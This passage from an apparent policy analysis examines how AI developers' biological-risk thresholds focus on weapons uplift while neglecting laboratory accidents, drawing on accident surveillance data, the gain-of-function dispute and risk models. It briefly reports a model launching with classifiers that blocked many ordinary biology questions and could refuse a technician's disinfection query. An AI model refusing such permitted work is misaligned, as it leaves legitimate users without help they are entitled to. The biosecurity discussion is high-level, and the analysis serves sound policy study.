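OpenAI's biological and chemical category covers a model's ability to speed up research and give more people access to it, including by helping with laboratory work. This includes helping a student find out why her cell cultures keep dying as well as helping a terrorist.

OpenAI links the category to much narrower harms. For the "High" threshold, the harm is more frequent biological or chemical terrorism by groups or individuals using known agents. For "Critical", it is more people being able to create new agents as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, which could kill millions.

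OpenAI chose its safeguards to fit these harms. At "High", it must protect the model from theft and add safeguards against misuse before release. At "Critical", it must stop developing the model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it commits to supporting pandemic preparedness. Better preparedness would help in an outbreak of any cause, but none of these measures involves checking whether a model gives safe advice to an honest technician.

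The "High" threshold indirectly covers one sort of accident. Suppose AI enables an amateur to grow a dangerous virus, and he infects his neighbours by mistake. The threshold depends on what a novice can create, whatever his motive, so safeguards that stop a terrorist should often stop this amateur too. But a test of uplift among novices would not measure the risk from a trained virologist who follows bad advice about disinfection, because she could already grow the virus without AI.

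OpenAI prioritises biological tests because a biological attack could do more harm than a chemical one, and it treats the results as indicators for chemical threats as well.

### When a test cannot rule out danger

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, describes how the company uses test results. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of proxies and compares the scores with preset levels. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If the score is high, the model may have reached it, so OpenAI considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model.

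OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI describes its finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment". In Porter's terms, this is expert discretion informed by numbers, well short of mechanical objectivity. Outsiders cannot predict the company's decision from the test scores alone.

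OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule out that it had. Anthropic reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) sets out the mixed evidence. Within a year, the company's models went from scoring below leading experts on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably outscoring them. In paper-based trials, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with an unrestricted version of the model got much higher grades and made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only the internet.

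If anything, Anthropic's one laboratory study suggested the opposite. In 2024 the company gave eight people basic laboratory tasks and found no evidence that AI helped. But the people without AI also did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that a lack of hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many had thought.

The company then activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous information.

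Whether a developer acts on an uplift result can depend on where it places the burden of proof. Suppose one developer adds safeguards only if a trial shows that AI helps, which requires the whole 95% interval for the risk ratio to lie above 1. A second developer adds them unless the trial rules out a doubling of the success rate, which requires the whole interval to lie below 2. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so only the second developer would add safeguards. If the trial had been four times as large with the same success rates, the interval would have been roughly 0.4 to 1.4, and neither developer would have added them.

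The second developer is more cautious when measurements are imprecise, which is the opposite of the McNamara fallacy. This approach also gives a developer a commercial reason to pay for better measurements, since a precise result might let it drop an expensive safeguard. Anthropic was already helping to fund a larger laboratory study when it published its account in September 2025.

However, the precaution applies only to risks that already have a threshold. Nobody can rule out that AI advice causes laboratory infections, but a developer that has never set a threshold for them does not have to act on that possibility.

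Anthropic said it focused on biology mainly because a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, and because cheaper DNA and standard laboratory kits have made the materials easier to obtain. Ease of measurement was not one of its main reasons, and the company acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the risk was and whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it.

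### How much uplift is too much

OpenAI's threshold requires "meaningful" help to novices but gives no figure, so a reader of the framework can't tell whether a risk ratio of 1.3 would be enough or whether it would take 3. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that several experts were worried about this gap. They thought nobody could turn the results into policy because the field had concentrated on producing metrics without first deciding how much risk to tolerate.

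Anthropic turned its uplift results into a safeguard, but it had to judge for itself how much uncertainty was acceptable. Another company could have seen the same results and released the model without the safeguard.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends a different order of work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI should first rank biological risks by their outcomes, then identify the AI capabilities that could lead to the worst outcomes, and only then build tests. CAISI would then compare accidents with attacks before deciding what to measure, though accidents might still rank low.

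The weak laboratory results published in February 2026 do not seem to have reassured developers. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. According to Teran, the companies assigned the two models equivalent risk levels. They thought the models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not provide expert-level help with new catastrophic weapons. Both models were more capable than those in the trial, so the companies could accept its results and still be cautious.

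Caution makes models less useful to honest users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with classifiers strict enough to block many ordinary biology questions. Hindustan Times reports that an August update cut these false blocks by about 85%, and that in September the company began giving vetted life scientists more access.

Overblocking could conceivably make accidents worse. A technician who has just spilled a dangerous culture might ask a model how to disinfect the bench and get a refusal. Checking scientists' credentials would fix that and is a sensible way to screen out terrorists, but it would not correct a wrong answer about which disinfectant to use.

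### "Attacks or accidents" in the law

European policymakers did include accidents in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. One of the four risks the Code names is that a model will enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear "attacks or accidents". OpenAI repeats the phrase in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the Code. The examples that follow the phrase are mainly about attackers, such as lowering the barriers for "malicious actors", though they also refer to the release of dangerous materials.

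OpenAI then leaves accidents out of the part of its document that sorts models by risk. The company has three tiers for this category and says they quantify capabilities "against weapons and threat development uplift metrics". A model in Tier 1 gives little advantage over a search engine, or a minor boost to experts. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. A model could therefore give unsafe advice to many hospital laboratories and remain in Tier 1. Other developers may deal with accidents differently, but OpenAI has no test for them.

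OpenAI could still learn of an accident through its incident-handling process. Staff, users, regulators or journalists can alert the company to a possible AI safety incident, and it then investigates the cause and decides whether it has to tell the authorities. This process does not require an uplift score, but somebody has to notice that AI was involved. A technician filling in an accident form may not think to mention that she asked a chatbot for the protocol.

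California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fit one of the types the Act lists, and the biological one is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon. An accident in a secret weapons programme might therefore qualify, but a leak from a vaccine laboratory would not, even if it killed 60 people.

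OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar figures, and its definition of systemic risk includes an incident with more than 50 deaths. This threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The lower threshold makes laboratory accidents harder to dismiss as too small to matter, because a laboratory outbreak could kill more than 50 people without becoming a pandemic.

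The handling of persuasion suggests that a legal text can bring back a risk that a company has dropped under its own criteria. The Code lists "harmful manipulation" as a separate risk, and OpenAI includes it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks it can address the problem better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand.

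Accidents did not get the same benefit, probably because they share the biological risk category with attacks. OpenAI had to write something new for manipulation, but for biological risk it already had a test of weapons uplift and could present that as its response to the whole category.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Governments also spend on biological risk without waiting for an uplift result. In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public funding. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's text, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them. Most of this is credit for using their models, along with some technical support, so it probably costs the companies less than the stated amount.

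The government justified the lab partly by saying that AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity". The lab's first tasks are to detect emerging biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, which would help after an attack, a laboratory leak or a natural outbreak. Its value therefore doesn't depend much on how far AI helps novices, so the government could fund it without settling that question.

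Preventing laboratory accidents is not among those first tasks. A new hospital test for unusual infections might limit the damage from a leak, but it would not stop a technician from pricking her finger. Britain's wider biological security policy does cover safety. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025) mentions international norms for both biosafety and biosecurity, although its foreword focuses on hostile states and groups that might exploit new technology.

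The same announcement also included money for testing models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which measures what advanced AI can do, and £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. The institute also studies cyberattacks and other risks, so only part of its money will go to biology. Still, on these figures, the government gave more new funding to the institute than to the £100 million lab.

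Google DeepMind has made a similar choice with its own resources. In July 2026, it launched a "bioresilience" programme to stop people misusing its models and to help governments and scientists prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

### New American rules on synthetic DNA

In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules on buying synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely order DNA sequences from commercial suppliers, and newer benchtop machines let them print their own. Screening an order means checking whether the sequence matches part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

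Screening of DNA orders is much older than uplift trials. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) aimed to stop "individuals with ill intent" from exploiting the industry, but compliance was voluntary. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that since 5 November, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test whether the screening works. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

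A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's whole institution. But privately funded laboratories are exempt, and NIST's work depends on funding that it may not receive. Another weakness, which Kevin Esvelt of MIT has pointed out, is that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them together, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*.

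Fear that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create has added to the pressure for screening DNA orders. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other AI executives signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening universal. But uplift results were at most one influence among several. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the policy's political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, support from the DNA industry and a number of biosecurity incidents. The industry has a commercial reason for its support. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a responsible company can lose business to one that skips it.

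Screening also produces numbers that people can use as targets. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Like the results of uplift trials, these figures are proxies, but they measure how well a defence works rather than how much an attacker might gain.

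Accidents are a small part of this policy. The White House issued it under a May 2025 executive order, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which mainly concerned experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. People fear these experiments partly because such a pathogen could escape. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* refers to "unintentional or deliberate misuse" of synthetic DNA, and Gammack likewise warns that people may request a dangerous sequence by accident. Screening could catch a researcher who has unknowingly ordered part of a toxin gene, but it doesn't affect what she does with a sample after it arrives.

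The rules might draw effort away from accident prevention. Esvelt expects them to create a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers (the Chinese term in 王's account can also mean biosecurity officers). In many universities, these officers also inspect laboratories and train staff to avoid infections. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an officer who faces heavy penalties for faulty purchase records, and none for a missed inspection, will spend more time on the records. An institution could prevent this by hiring someone else to keep the records.

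But knowing which laboratories have ordered risky sequences could also make inspections easier, because officers could start with those laboratories.

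## How laboratory accident risk has been counted, and what the counts miss

Canada and the United States publish yearly counts of laboratory accidents, so governments already measure at least part of a risk that AI developers leave out of their thresholds. But the two counts cover different microbes and different laboratories, and neither country records how much laboratory work people do. Researchers who want a worldwide figure have to search for accidents that somebody chose to publish.

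### Infections in journals and the news

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 people who caught an infection through laboratory work, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes from containment. These counts come from a search of journals, news reports and biosafety databases in English, Chinese and German. Errors in procedure, such as using the wrong protective equipment or washing hands badly, caused 69% of the infections.

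The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections and China for 11. American scientists and health agencies probably publish more of what goes wrong, since it seems unlikely that American laboratories really had more than 20 times as many infections. About a third of the total comes from one outbreak, in which investigators linked 109 *Salmonella* infections across 38 states to teaching and clinical laboratories. Some of those infected were children who lived with a student or employee. If nobody had connected those cases to laboratories, the review would have found about 200 infections.

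A count of infections among laboratory workers can also miss the worst accidents. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria, which infected 10,528 people. That is 34 times as many infections as in the main tally, but the accident is only one of 16 entries in the list of escapes, alongside incidents that infected nobody.

Researchers used to find more infections by asking laboratories directly. Blacksell and colleagues cite a 1951 survey in which the microbiologists Sulkin and Pike contacted about 5,000 laboratories and identified 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Laboratories have probably become safer since then, but surveys also find cases that never reach a journal. Blacksell and colleagues accept that their total could be the "tip of the iceberg". They add that when a disease is common, doctors often can't tell whether a technician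 caught it at work or elsewhere.

### Select agents in the United States

American law requires laboratories to report accidents with "select agents", a group of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together, collects the reports. The duty also covers unregistered hospital laboratories that unexpectedly find a select agent in a patient's sample. A "release" means that the agent exposed a worker or got past the first layer of containment, so in most releases the agent never leaves the building.

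As of July 2026, the latest annual report listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* covered 2024. Laboratories reported 273 releases that year, and 231 of them exposed someone. Employers provided 945 people with medical checks or treatment, and nobody fell ill.

The programme publishes two possible denominators: 230 registered organisations, and 8,902 people approved to handle select agents. Neither covers unregistered laboratories, through which 876 of the 945 people who needed medical attention were exposed. The other 69 come to about 8 for every 1,000 approved people. Dividing all 945 by 8,902 would wrongly put the figure at more than a tenth. No rate can be calculated for unregistered laboratories, which account for most of the exposures, because nobody knows how many of their technicians open samples that might contain a select agent.

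Researchers may also exclude this group on purpose. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* leaves out infections from necessary clinical work because it focuses on research and weapons. That is reasonable for its question, but a similar exclusion would remove many of the people in the American figures.

Reports have grown much faster than illnesses. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013), laboratories reported 639 releases between 2004 and 2010, or about 91 a year, and 11 of these involved infections. In 2023 the Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports, and one exposure led to illness. Laboratories may be reporting more of their minor incidents, but it is also possible that workers are having more accidents and getting better treatment afterwards.

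*Salmonella* is not a select agent, so an outbreak like the one in 38 states would not appear in these reports. The regulations also exempt some weakened strains. The programme says, correctly, that no laboratory worker has died since 2003 because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. That count excludes an American researcher who died in 2009 after catching plague at work, because he was working with one of the exempted strains. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) mention his death in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. Doctors gave preventive drugs to 92 of his colleagues and other contacts.

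### Compulsory reporting in Canada

Canada's system covers microbes that are much more ordinary. Any organisation that works with pathogens in Risk Group 2 or above, such as *Salmonella*, needs a licence and must report exposures to the Public Health Agency of Canada. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents that year, affecting 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected infections. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 63 incidents affecting 85 people.

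The 2024 figure amounts to 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences, compared with an average of 55.5 between 2016 and 2023. The difference was not statistically significant. Officials had also spent several years using webinars, online courses and inspections to teach laboratories how to report incidents, so better reporting may explain part of the increase.

Licences are a poor measure of activity because a small laboratory and a large hospital may hold one each. Between 2016 and 2023, government public health laboratories averaged 165 incidents per 1,000 licences, compared with 11.5 in private industry. Public health work might be 14 times as dangerous, or these laboratories might have more staff per licence or report their accidents more faithfully. The agency can't tell which, because it doesn't collect working hours or workforce size. In their 2026 paper, which covers 1,058 people exposed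 over nine years, Tran and colleagues warn readers not to treat its percentages as a measure of occupational risk.

One result in that paper suggests which accidents go unreported. Of the 12 people who had swallowed a pathogen, seven became infected. Of the 663 who had inhaled one, or may have, only six did. Swallowing a pathogen is probably not 60 times as dangerous as inhaling one. A technician who discovers that she has been handling *Brucella* on an open bench will report that she may have inhaled it, and usually she stays well. If she gets bacteria on her lunch, she may not suspect anything until she is ill, and if she never falls ill, nobody will report it. The reports listed the route as unknown for 11 of all 36 infected people.

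Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, also counted 355 reported incidents between 2016 and 2022 that exposed nobody, almost as many as the 361 confirmed exposures. Such incidents must be far more common than exposures, so most of them probably go unrecorded, either because the law doesn't require a report or because nobody files one. Tran and colleagues say that the scale of under-reporting cannot be estimated.

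### The gain-of-function dispute

In 2014, scientists argued over whether accident counts like these could be used to estimate the chance of a pandemic. Three years earlier, two research teams, one led by the virologist Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. Critics feared that an altered virus would infect a laboratory worker and spread. Their case grew stronger in 2014, when US government laboratories mishandled anthrax, sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS.

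The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published their estimate that December, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They started with select-agent work in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Workers there had caught four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. From outbreak models, they took a chance of between 5% and 60% that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely. They then multiplied the two:

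chance of a pandemic = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads

low estimate = 0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory-year

high estimate = 0.2% × 60% = 0.12% per laboratory-year

They rounded the high estimate to 0.1% and thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At a 0.1% chance, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work.

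Fouchier replied in January 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used an average for many laboratories and microbes, when the question was about flu viruses in a few specially equipped facilities. The infections they counted had not involved viruses. His own staff worked with extra layers of containment, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and would receive antiviral drugs and go into isolation after an accident. Taking these precautions into account, he estimated that an infection that spread to other people would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

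Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate amounts to one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two sides differed by a factor of at least three million. The small number of recorded infections explains very little of this gap. With only four infections, the 95% interval for the infection rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%, a factor of ten. Better records from the same laboratories would have narrowed that interval but would not have shown whether the rate applied to Fouchier's laboratory.

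The choice of denominator mattered too. Lipsitch and Inglesby's second estimate, based on records from a US government research institute, was one infection per 100 full-time workers a year. The 2013 paper on influenza escapes reports that 10,639 Americans had approval to handle select agents in 2010. If the number was similar in earlier years, the 11 infections between 2004 and 2010 come to about 1.5 a year per 10,000 approved people, roughly 70 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. But many approved people may seldom enter the laboratory, and counting hours worked would correct for that.

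The largest difference was over how much safeguards reduce the risk. Suppose vaccination, drugs and isolation would each stop nine in ten infections from spreading. If they fail independently, one infection in 1,000 gets past all three. But drugs and isolation work only if somebody notices the infection in time. If three in ten infections go unnoticed, about 31 in 1,000 will spread. Three in ten is a guess, though it is close to the share of infected Canadians whose route of infection was unknown. One correction of this size would not close a three-million-fold gap, but several might close much of it.

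Fouchier was right that infections with bacteria are weak evidence about a flu laboratory with special precautions. But his estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years is still hard to believe, because that is more than twice the age of the universe and his assumptions could easily be wrong. If there is even a one in 1,000 chance that his laboratory is no safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate implies, that possibility alone puts the risk at one pandemic in ten million years, more than 3,000 times the risk he calculated.

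The few relevant accidents do not establish how likely a laboratory infection is to spread to other people. None of the 11 infected Americans passed on the infection, but some of the bacteria that commonly infect laboratory workers, such as *Brucella*, rarely spread from person to person. SARS does, and Blacksell and colleagues list three escapes of the virus in 2003 and 2004. The escapes in Singapore and Taiwan caused one case each, and the one in Beijing caused 11 before health workers contained it.

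### The 2016 Gryphon assessment

During the funding pause, the US government hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Gryphon's 2016 report quantified accidents more fully than deliberate misuse. Gryphon modelled accidents from the initial spill or needle injury, through failed protective equipment, to an outbreak and its death toll. Its analysis of theft and attacks on laboratories was only partly quantitative, and it relied on qualitative judgement to assess the danger that somebody might misuse published results.

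The present pattern in AI biosecurity is the reverse. Gryphon could estimate how often a person drops a tube, because people drop things fairly predictably. It had no comparable way to estimate how often someone would decide to steal a virus. Uplift trials have not solved that problem, because they do not measure intent.

There was little research on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories, so Gryphon's analysts borrowed error rates from other industries for their accident figures. They mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones instead of relying on absolute probabilities. Two of the analysts, Ryan Ritterson and Rocco Casagrande, later wrote *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* (2017).

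The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a system in which experts review risky projects one at a time. Even after a long quantitative study, it set no maximum acceptable probability of an accident and left the decision to expert judgement.

### How AI could change the number of accidents

AI could make laboratory accidents more or less common in several ways, and there seem to be no field data on any of them. Most simply, it may lead people to do more laboratory work. If researchers use AI to find more experiments worth trying, technicians will handle more samples, and accidents will rise in proportion unless each procedure becomes safer.

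AI may also bring less experienced people into the laboratory. The Canadian evidence that inexperience is dangerous is weak. In the nine-year data, infected people had a median of 4.5 years' experience, compared with 8 years for those who were exposed but not infected, and students made up 22% of the first group and 10% of the second. Tran and colleagues consider the difference in experience too small to matter much in practice. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) covers nine incidents that led to infections, and most of the people affected were well educated and experienced. But both papers include only people who had accidents, so neither could detect it if novices had twice as many accidents per hour as their experienced colleagues. Canada's main figures also exclude unlicensed laboratories, so they would miss an accident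 involving an amateur who works in a garage with a chatbot's help.

Bad advice from models could also lead to accidents, and models gave plenty of it in the novice trial. Even correct advice can leave out safety precautions. A model might accurately explain how to identify a bacterium without mentioning that the work should be done in a ventilated cabinet. In the Canadian incident reports for 2024, people had usually worn gloves but were less consistent about masks and eye protection, so failing to remind them could matter.

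Good advice could prevent some of the same accidents. Many Canadian exposures happened when technicians opened culture plates on an ordinary bench without knowing the plates contained a dangerous microbe. A model that recognised early signs of *Brucella* from a technician's description could prompt her to stop and move the plate to a cabinet. AI could also help laboratories check their written procedures. Procedures that were missing, wrong or not followed properly contributed to 38% of the 2024 incidents.

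Automation would keep workers' hands away from needles and glass, which were involved in 17 of the 71 incidents. However, someone still has to clear a jammed machine, and equipment problems already contributed to a third of incidents. A robot can also repeat one mistake across hundreds of samples before anyone notices. Automation might therefore reduce the number of accidents but make some of them larger.

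The existing reports would not show which of these effects was strongest. Canada's standard categories for incident causes include human factors, training, equipment and communication, but not AI. If a technician followed a chatbot's faulty protocol, her employer would probably record the cause as a problem with procedures or human error. An analyst could learn that a chatbot was involved only if somebody had mentioned it in the written description.

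### Tests of laboratory-safety knowledge

Researchers can test a model's safety advice without waiting for accidents. *LabSafety Bench* includes 765 multiple-choice questions based on American workplace safety rules, and realistic scenarios in which a model has to identify the hazards. None of the 19 models in the expanded version of the study scored above 70% at identifying hazards, though some did much better on the multiple-choice questions. Those models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. *LABSHIELD*, the benchmark for AI systems that work in a physical laboratory, is closer to actual laboratory work.

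OpenAI has no threshold for a laboratory-safety score, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have one either. A passing score would be hard to set, because a model that misses 30% of hazards does not cause accidents in 30% of experiments. Its user may already know about the hazards or never ask. Lack of knowledge is also only one cause of accidents. A technician in a hurry may recap a needle even though she knows she shouldn't. Human factors, a category that includes lapses of concentration and deliberate shortcuts, contributed to 62% of the Canadian incidents in 2024.

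### A lower rate and a higher total

If AI makes each procedure safer and also leads people to do more of them, the total number of accidents can still go up. Suppose a group of laboratories carries out 10,000 procedures a year, with one exposure for every 1,000. After adopting AI, they carry out 20,000, with 0.7 exposures for every 1,000:

exposures before AI = 10,000 × 1 ÷ 1,000 = 10

exposures after AI = 20,000 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000 = 14

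The risk per procedure has fallen by 30%, but four more people are exposed each year. To keep the total from rising, the laboratories would have to halve the original rate, to 0.5 per 1,000 procedures. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the extra 10,000 procedures achieve, which might include a vaccine.

If a simpler form raises the share of exposures that staff report from 20% to 40%, reported exposures nearly triple, from 2 to 5.6, while actual exposures rise by 40%. The reported rate would mislead even a regulator who knew the number of procedures. It would rise by 40%, from 0.2 to 0.28 per 1,000 procedures, although the true rate had fallen by 30%.

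Reporting could also get worse. If busier staff reported only 10% of exposures, the regulator's count would fall from 2 to 1.4 even though four more people a year were exposed.

Canada's use of licences as the denominator would cause a further problem. If the same ten licensed laboratories did all the work in both years, actual exposures per licence would rise from 1 to 1.4. Even with perfect reporting, a regulator that did not count procedures would conclude that the laboratories had become more dangerous, and might discourage them from using the AI that had made each procedure safer.

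## Does measurability explain the focus on misuse?

The best evidence that measurability draws AI developers' attention away from accidents is OpenAI's response to the EU's Code of Practice. The Code had raised the issue of biological accidents, but OpenAI sorted its models into tiers by weapons uplift, the metric it already had.

Measurability is also one of the five criteria for OpenAI's list of tracked risks, and measuring a risk can lead to more work on it. Trials give developers a figure for uplift, researchers convert it into expected deaths, and that estimate helps to justify a larger trial. American war planners similarly kept learning about blast damage but learned little about fire damage. Someone at OpenAI who wanted to discuss laboratory infections would have no comparable figure to cite.

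However, researchers had published a test of laboratory-safety advice before OpenAI adopted its current thresholds, so the company could have built a threshold around a similar test. It may have had reasons other than measurability for not doing so.

### Whether misuse is more severe

An attack could be much worse than an accident. An attacker can choose a contagious virus, release it in several cities and hide the release. A laboratory worker who catches the same virus starts the outbreak in one place, and her colleagues know which microbe she was handling and may be able to isolate her. Most recorded laboratory infections involve microbes that could not cause a pandemic.

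Severity is therefore a good explanation for why OpenAI leaves out accidents such as a pricked finger. It does not explain as well why OpenAI also leaves out laboratory escapes of viruses that spread between people, since an escape could kill as many people as an attack with the same virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought a pandemic that began in a laboratory might kill more than a billion people. Deciding which risk is larger also requires probabilities, and those for misuse come mostly from expert judgement.

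### How GovAI estimates the harm from misuse

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, estimates how much AI could add to the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He leaves out anthrax and state weapons programmes, which he thinks need separate analysis. His model multiplies a chain of quantities, roughly as follows:

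expected deaths a year = people able to make the virus × share who try each year × share whom nobody stops × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in the epidemic

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer such a virus. He assumes that about three in ten million biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience would try in a given year. About one attack in five would start an epidemic, which would kill around 2.5 million people.

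He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises to about 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The trial by Hong and colleagues does not quite rule out a gain that large. At the top of its interval, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of nearly 11 percentage points. But participants worked with a harmless virus in a stocked laboratory, so the same increase would be harder to achieve with influenza.

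An uplift trial can help estimate only the first quantity in the chain. For the others, Righetti uses past bioterrorism cases, interviews, a forecasting survey and reference classes, which are comparable events from other fields used when an event has no precedent. An error in any one quantity changes the final estimate proportionally. If there are a tenth as many would-be attackers as he assumes, expected deaths are also a tenth as high, however good the trial was.

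Righetti gives a wide 90% range for the yearly chance without AI's help, from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed his report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without AI's help and 0.6% with it. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but his figures may have influenced theirs.

The ratio between the two results, about seven, may be more reliable than either result alone. For both scenarios, Righetti uses the same chance that an attack takes off, so an error in that chance would raise or lower both results without changing the ratio.

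### The same method for accidents

An analyst could estimate the risk of a laboratory pandemic in the same way. Suppose that 20 laboratories around the world work on viruses that could cause one, and that each has a 0.01% chance of doing so in a year, which was Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate:

chance of a pandemic from a laboratory = 20 × 0.01% = 0.2% a year

This is slightly more than Righetti's figure for lone attackers without AI. If AI led to half as much work again, equivalent to 30 laboratories, the chance would rise to 0.3%. If the pandemic killed 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's model, the extra 0.1 percentage points would mean 2,500 more expected deaths a year. Righetti suggests that the increase in his model, 12,000 expected deaths a year, would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. On that reading, 2,500 would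 probably qualify too.

These numbers are easy to attack. The number of laboratories is invented, and Fouchier would put the chance for each one millions of times lower. Righetti himself cites Fouchier's dispute with another critic, Lynn Klotz, as a case where experts reached very different conclusions from similar models. But his other example is nuclear terrorism, and disagreement about that did not stop him from estimating the risk of bioterrorism.

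Nobody has measured AI's effect on accidents, which might be a better reason for treating the two risks differently. But Righetti did not need a measured effect either. He assumed a gain of ten percentage points and worked out what would follow. Somebody else could assume that AI advice raises exposures per procedure by 10%, and ask forecasters for whatever the accident records lack.

Other things being equal, the risk of an attack rises when more people can make a virus, whereas AI could make accidents either rarer or more common. In the example, if AI increased the amount of work by half but made each laboratory 40% safer, the total chance of an accident would fall to 0.18%. A developer can sensibly limit help with weapons without knowing exactly how much that help matters, but limiting laboratory advice in the same way might remove advice that prevents infections. This difference is a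 good reason to use different safeguards for accidents, but it doesn't explain why developers have not estimated the risk of accidents.

### Old harms and new responsibilities

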